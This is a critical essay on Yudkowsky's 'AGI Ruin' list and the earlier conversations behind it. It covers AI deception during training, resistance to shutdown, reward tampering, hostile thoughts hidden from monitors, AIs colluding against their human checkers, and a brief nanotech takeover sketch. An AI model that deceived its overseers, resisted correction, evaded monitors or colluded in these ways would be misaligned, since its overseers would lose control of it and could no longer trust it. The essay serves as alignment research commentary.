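Yudkowsky begins with three preliminary points, numbered −3 to −1, before the main list. In the first, he assumes that readers already know the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence and can see why both are true. He writes that anyone who can't needs a different introduction. One reader complained that he therefore never argues that an AGI would try to kill everyone. This is largely right, since he hardly defends the premise that Ngo thought weakest, that AGIs will pursue large-scale goals of their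 own.

In point −2, Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for alignment. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out one enormous engineering task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't require a proof of safety, or an AI that shares human values exactly. If anyone survives, people have solved alignment in his sense. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting away from near-certain extinction, and that a group able to do so could probably push the risk below 5 per cent with slightly more effort. So when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he is claiming much more than the common worry that AIs might not share all our values.

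Yudkowsky adds in point −1 that none of this is impossible in principle. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing knowledge to a small change in how neural networks work. For decades, most networks passed their signals through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than a quarter. The correction that training sends back through the network therefore shrinks at every layer, and ten layers of sigmoids can by themselves weaken it about a million times. Its replacement, ReLU, outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger. ReLU works far better, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects alignment to have similarly simple solutions, but he expects people to face the first dangerous AGI without them.

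### One fatal mistake and several rivals

Items 1 to 9 concern the situation people will be in when AGI arrives, items 10 to 36 the methods they have for aligning it, and items 37 to 43 the people who are trying. Most of the items each rule out one way of avoiding disaster, so a mistake in one of those would restore only that possibility. The argument as a whole depends on far fewer items, chiefly 3, 4, 7, 10 and 21. One commenter instead thought that all 43 must be true for humanity to be doomed, and that this was statistically unlikely. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, all 43 would be true only about 11 per cent of the time.

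In item 1, Yudkowsky argues that AI won't stall once it has learned everything people can teach it. He points to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and passed all accumulated human knowledge of the game in about a day. He also cites a theoretical limit: one bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore single out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. People usually need far more evidence than that, so there is room to learn much faster than they do. It is harder to infer from Go how fast an AGI would learn about the physical world, where practice is slow and expensive.

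In item 2, Yudkowsky describes how a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone. It emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the products in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and strike at the same moment. He regards this as a lower bound, since a smarter mind would think of something better. He mentions "pretty detailed analysis" of what nanotechnology could do but doesn't summarise it, so readers of the list alone must take his word for it. One reader wished he had said clearly that the argument doesn't need nanotechnology, because an AI could do nearly as much by engineering diseases or seizing control of nuclear weapons.

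Item 3 is the centre of the argument. People usually solve hard engineering problems by failing, finding out why and trying again, and they can do this with weak AIs. But at some level of ability a misaligned AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky calls the first time anybody runs an AI at that level the "first critical try". An AI might reach that level by being able to design nanotechnology and get onto the internet without permission, or to hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He thinks that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which of their ideas worked.

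This reason is hard to fault because it is close to true by definition. How much follows from it depends on how well the harmless tries prepare people for the critical one. Paul Christiano, among others, thought Yudkowsky undervalued the harmless tries.

Yudkowsky also argues that time is limited. In item 4 he says people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading group is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the large groups held back, he argues, smaller ones would reach that point later with less computing power. He gives no basis for either number, but his argument requires only a short gap and one group that doesn't care about safety. His usual example of such a group was Facebook AI Research,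 whose leaders he accused of disdaining all talk of AGI safety.

Yudkowsky argues that a careful group can't save the world by building an AI too weak to be dangerous. In item 5 he gives the example of a sponge, which is safe, but building one doesn't stop Facebook from destroying the world with a dangerous AI six months later. He concludes in item 6 that whoever has the first AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", one large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one.

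His example of a pivotal act is burning all the GPUs in the world, using nanotechnology to find them. He says he doesn't advocate this and that it slightly overstates the power required. Every pivotal act he knew of was outside what people can respectably propose in public, so he chose one he could disown. The acts he took more seriously were presumably still discussed only in conversation. In an older, gentler example among alignment researchers, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them half a million researcher-years in a single year to finish the work on alignment.

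A reader asked how this fitted with Yudkowsky's earlier assurance that he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world. Yudkowsky replied that burning every cluster of more than four GPUs, and preventing new ones, would save the world for an extended period. He said he was safe to be around because no such option would ever be available.

Many people hoped for a weak pivotal act, done with an AI too limited to be dangerous. In item 7, Yudkowsky flatly denies that any exist. He argues that the other groups will resist and are about as capable as the group trying to stop them, so an AI that can overcome them must be able to think of things its makers could not. Such an AI is no longer weak enough to be safe. But his main support is that nobody had ever named a weak pivotal act, and in the comments he kept challenging readers to name one.

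One reader suggested that a modest AI could help the superpowers coordinate an emergency response. Someone replied that superpowers willing to coordinate don't need an AI to do it. Another reader proposed that an AI should write design tools for nanotechnology rather than designs, so that humans could check the tools piece by piece and do the designing themselves. Yudkowsky said he had needed more than five seconds to think about this one, which was "already a huge victory". The failure of several suggestions is fairly weak evidence that none could succeed, so item 7 remains closer to an assertion than an argument, even though much of the list depends on it. Researchers who expected a slow takeoff also doubted that a single decisive act would be necessary.

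Yudkowsky then argues, in item 8, that nobody can build an AI that is capable of the pivotal act and nothing else. He compares this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, which is impossible because whatever lets it drive red cars also lets it drive blue ones. He concludes in item 9 that any AI strong enough to save the world is also strong enough to kill everyone, and that its builders must actively keep it from doing so, as reactor operators keep a nuclear core from melting down.

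### From safe practice to dangerous use

In item 10, Yudkowsky argues that developers have to train alignment in conditions where failure is harmless and rely on it to hold in conditions where failure is fatal, because they can't train an AI by letting it kill its operators and then marking this as an error. This change in conditions is the distributional shift he worries about most, and he thinks it is enough on its own to rule out many naive proposals.

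Yudkowsky argues in item 11 that developers also can't make the training more like the real task. A million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, and people would notice a thousand attempts to burn the world's GPUs. The AI's abilities therefore have to generalise far beyond its training, and its good behaviour has to generalise with them. A reader proposed raising the stakes a little at a time, with each AI helping to supervise the next, so that nothing ever has to generalise far. Yudkowsky asked what such an AI would do in the six months before Facebook destroyed the world. His reply assumed that time was short and that there was no weak pivotal act, and it left open whether the gradual method would work if people had longer.

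In item 12, Yudkowsky says that problems may first appear at high intelligence, or return there after a patch seemed to fix them. This is a modest assertion, since he says only "may". Item 13 makes a more interesting argument about the order in which problems appear. An AI can learn to look aligned in order to deceive its programmers. Yudkowsky doesn't know how early this will happen compared with other problems, so he guesses that about half of them will appear before it and half after.

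Suppose there are twenty problems and deception is the tenth to appear. Researchers meet the first nine in systems that can't yet deceive anyone, but the last ten appear only after AIs can hide them. If deception were the third problem to appear, seventeen would come after it, and if it were the eighteenth, only two would. If every position is equally likely, an average of nine and a half problems come after deception. So "around half" is a reasonable guess for someone with no information, but any evidence about when deception appears would change it.

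Researchers could respond by producing the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if they foresaw every problem, produced each one in advance, and found solutions that still worked when the real problems arose. He remarks drily that this "sounds possibly kinda hard". Suppose researchers have a 90 per cent chance of success at each of these three steps for each of the ten later problems. If the chances are independent, they get through all thirty steps only about 4 per cent of the time. This matters most if a single failure would kill everyone, as he believes.

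Some situations may be impossible to rehearse, such as the one in item 14, where an AI sees a real chance to kill and replace its programmers. The AI can seriously weigh that choice only once it has the chance. Developers could simulate the situation in a toy setting and train the AI against the bad choice, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce patches that would break "with near-certainty" in a superintelligence. The only reason he gives for the near-certainty is that a superintelligence would be far outside the conditions it was trained in and thinking very different thoughts.

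Item 15 relies on an analogy with human evolution, which Yudkowsky uses several more times. Natural selection shaped people only to leave copies of their genes, which biologists call inclusive fitness. In his account, the rapid rise of modern humans took about 50,000 years, and people's desires still served their fitness when farming began, some 40,000 years in. Then technology advanced in a single burst, and people acquired contraception. Many of the conditions that had kept their behaviour in line with fitness failed together, late in the process and very quickly. He expects the conditions that keep an AI's behaviour in line with its designers' aims to fail in the same way if its abilities jump.

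Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that AI training differs from natural selection, and he replies that evolution is the only process of this kind that anyone has seen produce general intelligence. That is a reason to take the case seriously but also to be cautious, because nobody can tell from one case which of its features would recur.

### Training on a target does not instil it

In item 16, Yudkowsky again uses evolution to argue that even a perfect training target might produce the wrong goal. Natural selection applied one simple, exact standard for a very long time, yet people want food, sex, friendship and much else, and hardly anyone wants to maximise inclusive fitness. He says there are also "deep theoretical reasons" to expect the same of AI, but he offers only a remark that the first solutions a search finds don't pursue the target itself.

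In item 17, Yudkowsky asserts more generally that developers in 2022 could score what a system did but had no general method for giving it a chosen internal property or checking that the property was there. He considers this dangerous because a system that only pretends to be aligned behaves the same during training as one that really is.

The next difficulty, in item 18, is with the target itself. Yudkowsky argues, without drawing on evolution, that an AI can get a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give it. He says that even an AI that had learned to care only about the reward would kill them, because it would then control the reward permanently.

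Item 19 is about making a system care about things in the world rather than its own inputs. If an AI's goal is for a webcam to show happy people, it can point the webcam at a film. Yudkowsky claims that no known method reliably makes a system care about the people themselves. He admits that humans came to care about things outside their own heads at least partly by accident. A reader took this as good news, because it shows that crude training can produce a mind that cares about complicated things. Yudkowsky answered that nothing about how this happened in humans suggests how to make an AI care about a particular thing chosen in advance.

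Human judges also make systematic mistakes. Suppose people who rate an AI's answers tend to prefer confident ones. A system that learns to predict their ratings accurately will learn this preference too, and if it then tries hard to get high ratings, it will give confident answers even when they are false. More data of the same kind makes the system better at exploiting the error. In item 20, Yudkowsky takes this to the extreme and says that perfectly maximising the rewards human operators assign would kill them.

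### Why abilities would outlast good intentions

Items 21 and 22 contain the claim that MIRI's researchers went on to stress most, that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far". Yudkowsky argues in item 21 that "reality hits back" at false beliefs but not at bad goals. An assistant that was wrong about how trains work, for example, would make bad plans in every city, and each failure would help to correct it. An assistant that wanted people to report being satisfied, rather than to be well served, would make no mistakes as long as the two coincided, so training would have nothing to correct. If it later became able to obtain the reports in some other way, it would stop helping people, even though it still understood trains as well as before.

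The asymmetry is real, and it is one of the better reasons in the list. But by itself it shows only that nothing will repair a goal that came out wrong, and it gives no reason to think that a correct goal would later go wrong.

In item 22, Yudkowsky tries to explain why he expects training to find general intelligence much more easily than alignment. He says that a fairly simple "core structure" explains why general intelligence works, which is why brains that evolved for finding food could also take people to the Moon. Alignment, he says, has no such core. His only support for these two claims is the Moon landings and humans' indifference to inclusive fitness. One commenter disagreed with the claim about alignment, arguing that an AI that understands what agents and values are should find "work out what this person values" a fairly simple idea.

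Soares restated the claim in his own essay, which the MIRI newsletter of July 2022 summarises next to Yudkowsky's list. He predicted that AI capabilities will start to generalise very well, and that by default this will destroy people's ability to direct the AI and break whatever was keeping it corrigible. He called this the "sharp left turn" and thought very little research was addressing it.

### Two kinds of safe AGI, and what is wrong with each

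Yudkowsky says in item 24 that people often miss how hard alignment is because they switch between two plans. One is to build an AI that wants what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. It would be safe to let such an AI run the future without listening to anybody. He thinks this goal is far too complicated to teach an AI on the first try.

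The other plan is to build an AI that doesn't share all our values but is corrigible. He considers this less hopeless but still lethally unworkable. In item 23 he says that corrigibility does not come naturally to any mind that picks its actions by their results, since "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead".

He adds that MIRI had tried and failed to write down a formula for an agent that lets people switch it off. To see the difficulty, suppose that bringing the coffee is worth 10 to a machine. If being off is worth less than 10, the machine has a reason to guard the switch. If being off is worth more, it has a reason to press the switch itself or trick someone into pressing it. If the two are exactly equal, it is indifferent and has no reason to keep the switch working.

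Yudkowsky compares making an AI accept shutdown to making an AI that is good at arithmetic believe that 222 + 222 = 555. Developers could train it to give this answer, but the method it uses to add unfamiliar numbers would still lead to 444, and a similar problem such as 221 + 223 would expose the conflict. A reader added that the false belief would need protection from the AI's general ability to correct its own errors, and that this protection would need protecting in turn. The analogy is apt if resistance to shutdown is as much a part of general intelligence as correct addition is of arithmetic. Yudkowsky assumes that it is, based on instrumental convergence.

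### Watching the AI, and setting AIs to watch each other

Yudkowsky also argues that people can't rely on inspecting an AI for bad motives if training can't guarantee good ones. In item 25 he says that nobody knows what is going on inside large neural networks, and that graphs of where a model directs its attention don't reveal whether it was planning to kill us. In item 26 he says that detecting such a plan would not be enough. If DeepMind found murderous plans in a medium-strength system and declined to run it, DeepMind still wouldn't know how to build a strong system without such plans, and another company might go ahead two years later.

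Training a network against a detector of hostile thoughts could even make matters worse. Suppose a network has a hundred hostile patterns of thought and the detector recognises ninety of them. If developers train the network until the detector finds nothing, they may remove those ninety and keep the ten it misses. The network would be less hostile, but the detector would be useless for finding the hostile patterns that remain. Yudkowsky says in item 27 that this kind of training partly rewards better thoughts and partly rewards hostile thoughts that are harder to detect.

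Several items concern whether people can check an AI's proposals before acting on them. Yudkowsky argues that an AI smarter than people considers options they would never think of (28) and that its proposals take effect in a world they don't fully understand (29). If people could work out all the consequences of a plan themselves, he says, the AI that made it would have to be much weaker than they are in that area, and therefore of no use for a pivotal act (30). Observing the AI's behaviour doesn't help either, he adds, because an AI that understands its situation can hide that it does (31).

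Some readers objected that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky replied that this fails when the checker has flaws and the search is powerful. If a checker wrongly approves one bad plan in a million and an AI searches through a billion bad plans, it will find about a thousand that pass. When another commenter asked how long he would need to check a textbook that a barely capable AGI had spent a year writing, Yudkowsky suggested that it might be impossible. He thought he might notice who was out to get him if the authors were hostile copies of himself who had worked for 200 years, but not if they had worked for 200,000.

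Items 32 and 33 are about AIs that learn by imitating human text. Yudkowsky argues that words record only the surface of human thinking, so a system can't learn to think from them unless it becomes powerful enough to model the people who wrote them. By then, he argues, it is no longer just imitating. He also says, without offering evidence, that whatever goes on inside a model like GPT-3 is very likely "incredibly alien".

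He also dismisses plans to keep AIs in check with other AIs. In item 34 he asserts that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Item 35 describes how two AIs might cooperate when one designs nanotechnology and secretly wants staples, and the other checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs, and the checker, unlike a human, could verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code. Alternatively, the designer could hide a new AI in its plans that the checker can see will divide everything fairly between them.

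Yudkowsky argues that isolating an AI wouldn't work either. In item 36 he imagines showing thirteenth-century people the plans of an air conditioner. They could read every detail and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine exploits laws of physics they don't know. He thinks people understand their own minds about as poorly, so they should expect to lose to a superintelligence that talks to them, and to be unable to explain afterwards how it won.

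### Reasons, analogies and assertions

Many of the 36 technical items mix several kinds of support. Sorted roughly by their main kind, 21 give a reason that readers can follow and test, six rely on an analogy or example, and nine are assertions.

| Main support | Items |
|---|---|
| A reason | 3–6, 9–11, 13, 14, 18, 20, 21, 23, 26–32, 35 |
| An analogy or example | 1, 8, 15, 16, 24, 36 |
| An assertion | 2, 7, 12, 17, 19, 22, 25, 33, 34 |

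Items 7, 17, 19 and 25 each amount to a claim that nobody knows how to do something. Yudkowsky could hardly prove such a claim, but anyone could refute it by doing the thing once.

Yudkowsky appeals to evolution in only four items, 15, 16, 21 and 22, but they are important because they link good behaviour in training to disaster afterwards. Without them, a reader would still have reasons to fear that alignment might not carry over to dangerous situations, but much less reason to share his view that, on the current course, everyone dies with a probability of roughly 1.

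### The field, and who could have written the list

In the last seven items, Yudkowsky turns from AI to the people working on it. In item 37, he describes how bright young scientists take on a problem, ignore the cynical veterans, find the problem much harder than they expected, and become cynical veterans themselves. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI had no veterans to warn them, and they expected a carefully chosen group to make significant progress in one summer on getting machines to use language and reason. Yudkowsky argues that with AGI, the first big disappointment would kill everyone before they could learn from it. He therefore tells people to become pessimistic now, since they can already predict that experience would make them so.

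Yudkowsky says in item 38 that the field of AI safety is making no real progress and could not recognise progress if it happened. He thinks most people in it choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. In item 40 he doubts that funders could solve this by paying famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each, because such people are used to finding out quickly whether they are right, and neither they nor the funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He has slightly more hope for large prizes, promised in advance and paid only once somebody has done good work. In item 42 he says that nobody has a plan for survival, or at least none in which he can't immediately see gaping holes. He writes in item 43 that in a world that was going to survive, half the people who went into string theory would have worked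 on alignment instead. He offers no evidence for these claims beyond his own judgement of the people and work he knew.

In item 39, Yudkowsky says he worked all this out from "the null string", a programmer's term for an empty input, meaning that nobody had to persuade him. He finds it hard to be hopeful about researchers who waited for someone else to persuade them.

In item 41, Yudkowsky says that reading the list and agreeing with it can't make anyone a core alignment researcher. He says "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you" is what makes somebody "a peer of its author". He is sure that some of his analysis is wrong, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction, and he says that finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. Apparently, nobody else had written it during the five years or so that he was busy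 with other things.

Yudkowsky allows for one hopeful explanation of why nobody else had written the list, that somebody knew all of it but never tried because they couldn't write comprehensibly. He doesn't think this is likely. He had spent 21 years on the problem and had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse. Since he was still the one writing the list, he concluded that nobody else could. Several researchers disputed this as soon as they read it.

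## Records of the conversations, set beside the written versions

By June 2022, Yudkowsky had been making some of the points in *AGI Ruin* aloud for more than eight years. He and others recorded a few of those conversations, and Ngo kept many of the comments on his draft. Anyone can therefore compare at least part of the discussion with the written versions to see what was left out.

### Who was talking, and who edited the record

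On 27 October 2013, five people met to argue about MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, represented the institute. The others were Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysics postdoc who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) recorded much of the meeting, then edited and paraphrased the transcript to make it clearer and shorter and to keep some of it private. The resulting document, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is 62 pages long.

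The five found it hard to agree on what they had said. Steinhardt drafted a summary of their disagreements, but Yudkowsky thought it put several of his views badly and wrote his own versions. Steinhardt kept his own versions too and set Yudkowsky's beside them. The group also cut a couple of points whose wording it could not settle. After a later meeting, Karnofsky wrote the summary for MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), and Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky edited it. Since one afternoon's talk took this much negotiation, a single author writing up many years of it was unlikely to satisfy everyone.

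Paul Christiano argued with Yudkowsky in comment threads on Arbital, a website that hosted many of Yudkowsky's explanations of alignment problems. Christiano also gave an interview on 13 August 2019, which AI Impacts published with light edits as *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019).

The longest record is a series of chats from late 2021 on Discord, a messaging service, in channels that MIRI had set up for them. Ngo and Yudkowsky started on 5 September, with Nate Soares moderating. Christiano, Karnofsky and several others joined later, and *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) closed the series. The editors corrected typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages for clarity, and removed the names of people who didn't want to be cited. MIRI called the logs "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Filan interviewed Ngo about his report and these chats in *First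 Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP.

These records are a small sample, and the speakers were conscious of an audience. Ngo told Yudkowsky during their first session that he hoped to "get these ideas into a public format". Yudkowsky, typing in a chat channel, declined to speculate about routes to AGI "in print". At the start of a follow-up chat, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander said he assumed that both of them could edit the log before releasing it. So the records show that people made these arguments in conversation, but the absence of an argument is weak evidence that nobody made it in private.

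Yudkowsky asked readers of the 2021 logs not to describe any point as his main one, because what he argued depended on what the other person doubted. In earlier years people had doubted the orthogonality thesis, or that superintelligence was possible at all, but by 2021 most of those he argued with had other doubts. This helps explain why he could not find a good order for *AGI Ruin*.

### The pivotal act

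In the 2013 transcript, Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to do it. Karnofsky thought the problem far too hard for one small team and wanted a large academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky replied that he would be much keener on this if he could picture everyone knowing how to build a friendly AI without somebody having built an AGI five years earlier. Item 4 of *AGI Ruin* raises the same worry about rivals. Nobody in the transcript mentions a pivotal act, a single decisive act as the remedy. The nearest thing to it is Yudkowsky's remark about AIs whose makers are unsure of them and keep humans in the loop. He thought the makers should use such an AI to get out of that position, not to reshape the galaxy.

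Eight years later he had the whole argument ready and gave it to Ngo within ten minutes. He said there would be, at best, a period of three months to two years when only a few groups had AGI, and one of them would have to use it to stop the rest. His example was building self-replicating nanosystems to melt all the world's GPUs. He said he chose this example because he could disown it if anyone was shocked.

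Items 4 and 6 of *AGI Ruin* follow this closely, with burning in place of melting, but Yudkowsky left out two qualifications. In the conversation, the two years in item 4 had been the top of a best-case range. He had also told Ngo that he had another, unnamed act in mind, which would be easier to align and just as far outside respectable politics. In the list he says only that burning GPUs isn't what anyone should actually do with an AGI.

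He later gave a different reason for the example. In a comment on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay arguing against such acts, he said he had talked about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", since vague plans easily sound less frightening than they are. The two reasons are compatible but in tension. The example showed how drastic a pivotal act would be without revealing which one he favoured.

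In the chat, Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, using AI to make faster progress on alignment than people can. He had named much the same aim in his report. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Yet none of the 43 items discusses an AI that does alignment research, although this was the first hope Ngo raised with him. Items 28 to 30, on the difficulty of checking an AI's work, would count against the idea, but readers have to make that connection themselves.

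Yudkowsky also made concessions to Ngo that are missing from the list. He said he would change direction at once if somebody found a pivotal act that required only proving theorems. He imagined aliens promising to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Humanity might then have a chance with a shallow system that had memorised many proof patterns and could search very deeply. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out. He also thought an AI would be less dangerous if it studied data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run than if it devised its own experiments.

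In each case, he objected that nobody could save the world that way. In item 7 he keeps this conclusion, that no weak pivotal act exists, but leaves out the ranking of tasks by danger, which would be more useful to someone deciding what to ask of an AI.

After *AGI Ruin* appeared, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed why they had said so little about pivotal acts before. One of them, who largely agreed with Yudkowsky, thought most people in the community would have found it obvious that if many groups deploy AGI, at least one will destroy the world. Yet this reader thought they had mostly avoided the conclusion that one of the first groups must then find a fast way to stop the others. The reader's explanation was that some people treated alignment as an enjoyable puzzle whose rules left such questions out, while others wanted to sound serious and respectable, and pivotal acts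 sound frightening and strange.

Another reader admitted avoiding the subject because talking about it might give bad actors ideas, and because people better at mathematics and philosophy were presumably already working through it in private. If many people reasoned this way, each took the others' silence as a sign of a private discussion that may hardly have existed. This is one person's account, but it suggests that on some subjects there may have been little oral tradition to write down, a possibility that complaints about unwritten arguments tend to overlook.

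The first reader replied that this caution had done more harm than good. The reader recommended thinking about a risky subject alone, then discussing it with friends over an encrypted messaging app, then contacting more people, and publishing once the discussion was clearly valuable and there was no strong reason for silence. A third commenter doubted that avoidance explained much, arguing that many researchers expected gradual progress with plenty of early warnings, and so had little reason to plan for a sudden decisive act. Ngo had taken roughly this position in the chats.

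### Learning from failures before the critical one

Yudkowsky was making the argument about the first critical try in 2013, long before it had that name. He called the difficulty a context change. Steinhardt suspected him of not trusting statistical guarantees, and Yudkowsky answered that he trusted them to hold exactly as stated. Suppose someone draws a thousand balls from a well-mixed barrel and none is bad. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, gives the next ball a 1 in 1,002 chance of being bad. Yudkowsky was happy with that sort of figure, provided that the next ball comes from the same barrel. He argued that a superintelligence would be like a ball from a different barrel, because its situation would differ in many ways from anything its makers had been able to test.

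Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy only because it has no other way to make them smile. Once it can produce smiling faces directly, it fills the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found this implausible. The AI would need a detailed understanding of human happiness to make people smile, and they thought it odd that an AI with that understanding would have such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI fully understood the difference between happiness and smiling, but its programmers didn't know its goal because they had checked only its behaviour.

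Steinhardt then objected that the world changes all the time, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would break down long before it became powerful. Amodei added that a large share of the AIs that might end the world could make some such mistake first and so never become a threat. Yudkowsky answered that "reality bites back" at false beliefs. An AI that thinks things fall upwards will find out it is wrong, but if a tenth of its goals change, the other nine tenths give it no way to detect the error. He said an AI has to work in order to be safe, but working isn't enough to make it safe.

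Item 21 of *AGI Ruin* makes the same argument in nearly the same words, but about a different kind of machine. In 2013, Yudkowsky imagined programmers giving the AI an explicit rule for working out its goals. He expected writing the rule to be about a tenth of the work, with the rest going into making sure it survived while the AI rewrote itself. He also thought that neural networks had lost out to other methods, until Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". By 2022, his concern was that training would fail to correct a network's goals. The asymmetry between beliefs and goals carries over to neural networks fairly well, since it doesn't depend on hand-written code. Someone who reads only the list would not guess that the argument is older than the methods he applies it to.

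The 2013 transcript also helps explain the low standard he set in 2022. He told Steinhardt that if anyone could show a superintelligence to be 90 per cent likely to work, a little more effort would surely raise this to 99.99999 per cent. He reasons the same way in *AGI Ruin*, but starts from near-certain extinction. Both times he treated partial success as an unstable middle ground without giving much of a reason.

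Nothing in the list corresponds to an important statement Yudkowsky made in 2013. He said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters, which people could plot on neat charts. He didn't expect this, because he thought the worst problems would arise only after an AI began rapidly improving itself. So his pessimism about trial and error rested partly on a forecast about the order of events, and he had said which observation would weaken it.

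Christiano pressed the same point on Arbital. He wanted to turn as many alignment problems as possible into learning problems. A system would learn from human judgements, for instance, that people dislike plans with huge side effects. He argued that hand-written solutions had a poor record in AI, and that learning would replace vague philosophical questions with precise technical ones. Which problems were hard to learn would then be an empirical question, and he hoped Yudkowsky would at least agree about that.

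Yudkowsky replied that they might not be able to test their disagreement before the "mission-critical stage". Christiano could discount failures in simple systems by saying that more capable ones would do better, and Yudkowsky could discount successes in toy models by saying that the tests were too much like the training. He added that he did not object to trying both approaches in parallel, which is more accommodating than anything he says about rival approaches in *AGI Ruin*.

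In his 2019 interview, Christiano said that "evidence will roll in once we have more powerful AI systems", and listed some of what he expected to learn. Researchers might see an AI behave well only in order to betray people later, despite modest efforts to prevent it. They would find out how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and whether simple supervision misses things the models know. He thought the people at MIRI doubted that humanity could "wing it" because doing things right is generally much harder than just doing them.

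Christiano also explained why he put the expected loss from misalignment at only about 10 per cent of the future's value, a figure he said he had made up. He thought the odds were about two to one that there was a serious problem. If there was, people might cope with it by making an effort, solve it on paper in advance, or decide not to build such AIs. If, purely for illustration, each of these safeguards has an even chance of failing, all three fail in one case out of eight. The risk is then two thirds of an eighth, or about 8 per cent. Christiano noted that the safeguards are not independent, since an incompetent civilisation would be worse at all of them.

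By the same arithmetic, if Yudkowsky is right that the first critical try leaves people unable to cope by trying, one safeguard disappears and the risk in this illustration doubles to about 17 per cent. The risk stays far below certainty unless the other safeguards also fail, so he needed separate arguments against them.

By November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky were looking for a test they could both accept, and their exchange went much as Yudkowsky had feared on Arbital. They argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Christiano expected important AI abilities to improve fairly steadily. Yudkowsky thought EfficientZero, if the results were true, falsified this view for the most AGI-like part of the field. One outside estimate was that an earlier program would have needed about four times as many frames. Christiano answered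 that yearly improvements of roughly four, two and four times weren't astonishing for a problem that few people worked on and that had little economic value.

When asked what would seriously challenge his view in advance, Christiano named a major application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field. He offered to predict future results, but he found explaining his view "slow going" and was inclined to give up. Their argument matters for the first critical try because steady growth in abilities would make each system reasonable practice for the next, while a jump could mean that the last harmless system reveals little about the first dangerous one.

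In the list, Yudkowsky forecasts rapid gains and problems that appear late. He doesn't mention that a well-informed colleague disputed both forecasts, or that the two had tried and largely failed to find an earlier test.

### Why a capable machine would resist correction

In item 23, Yudkowsky spends one sentence on MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that lets people switch it off. The 2013 transcript covers the same problem in several pages, which are more persuasive. In it, Yudkowsky asked for a design in which an AI that can rewrite itself has no reason to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt said he would be somewhat surprised if known techniques didn't solve the problem.

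Steinhardt first suggested a program that checks an input at regular intervals and stops whenever the input is a one. Yudkowsky objected that this check belongs to the computer the mind runs on, and that the mind would build another computer without that check as soon as it could. Steinhardt next proposed an AI that pursues its goal as well as it can, on condition that the button always works. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an AI could keep the button in perfect order and block anyone reaching for it. Steinhardt agreed. He ended by saying that the hard version depended on other unsolved problems, such as how an AI should reason about a world that includes itself, and that these should be solved first.

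The two failed attempts in one afternoon show the reader what goes wrong, which a bare report of failure would not, though they don't prove that the problem is insoluble. Yudkowsky had compared the general difficulty to whack-a-mole with a hundred moles. The moles are means such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, and a rule against one leaves the others available. This comparison, too, would have been useful in the list, where he assumes readers accept instrumental convergence.

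Steinhardt didn't accept all of it, objecting that when Yudkowsky spoke of a "rational agent", he was already making strong assumptions about what an AI would look like. Yudkowsky replied that the assumptions were very mainstream. Ngo later judged his own version of this premise to be the weakest step in the case for AI risk. So when Yudkowsky left the premise almost undefended in 2022, he had known for more than eight years that able critics doubted it.

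Ngo took up the same doubt in the 2021 chats. He thought an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems, or even at science, without having goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky said such skills draw on deep patterns of problem-solving that also work for manipulating people and taking over the world. He used the comparison with red and blue cars that became item 8. Ngo asked several times what the deep patterns were, and Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't had much luck explaining them to anyone. He had been working on how to explain them with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and had mainly learned how much there was to explain.

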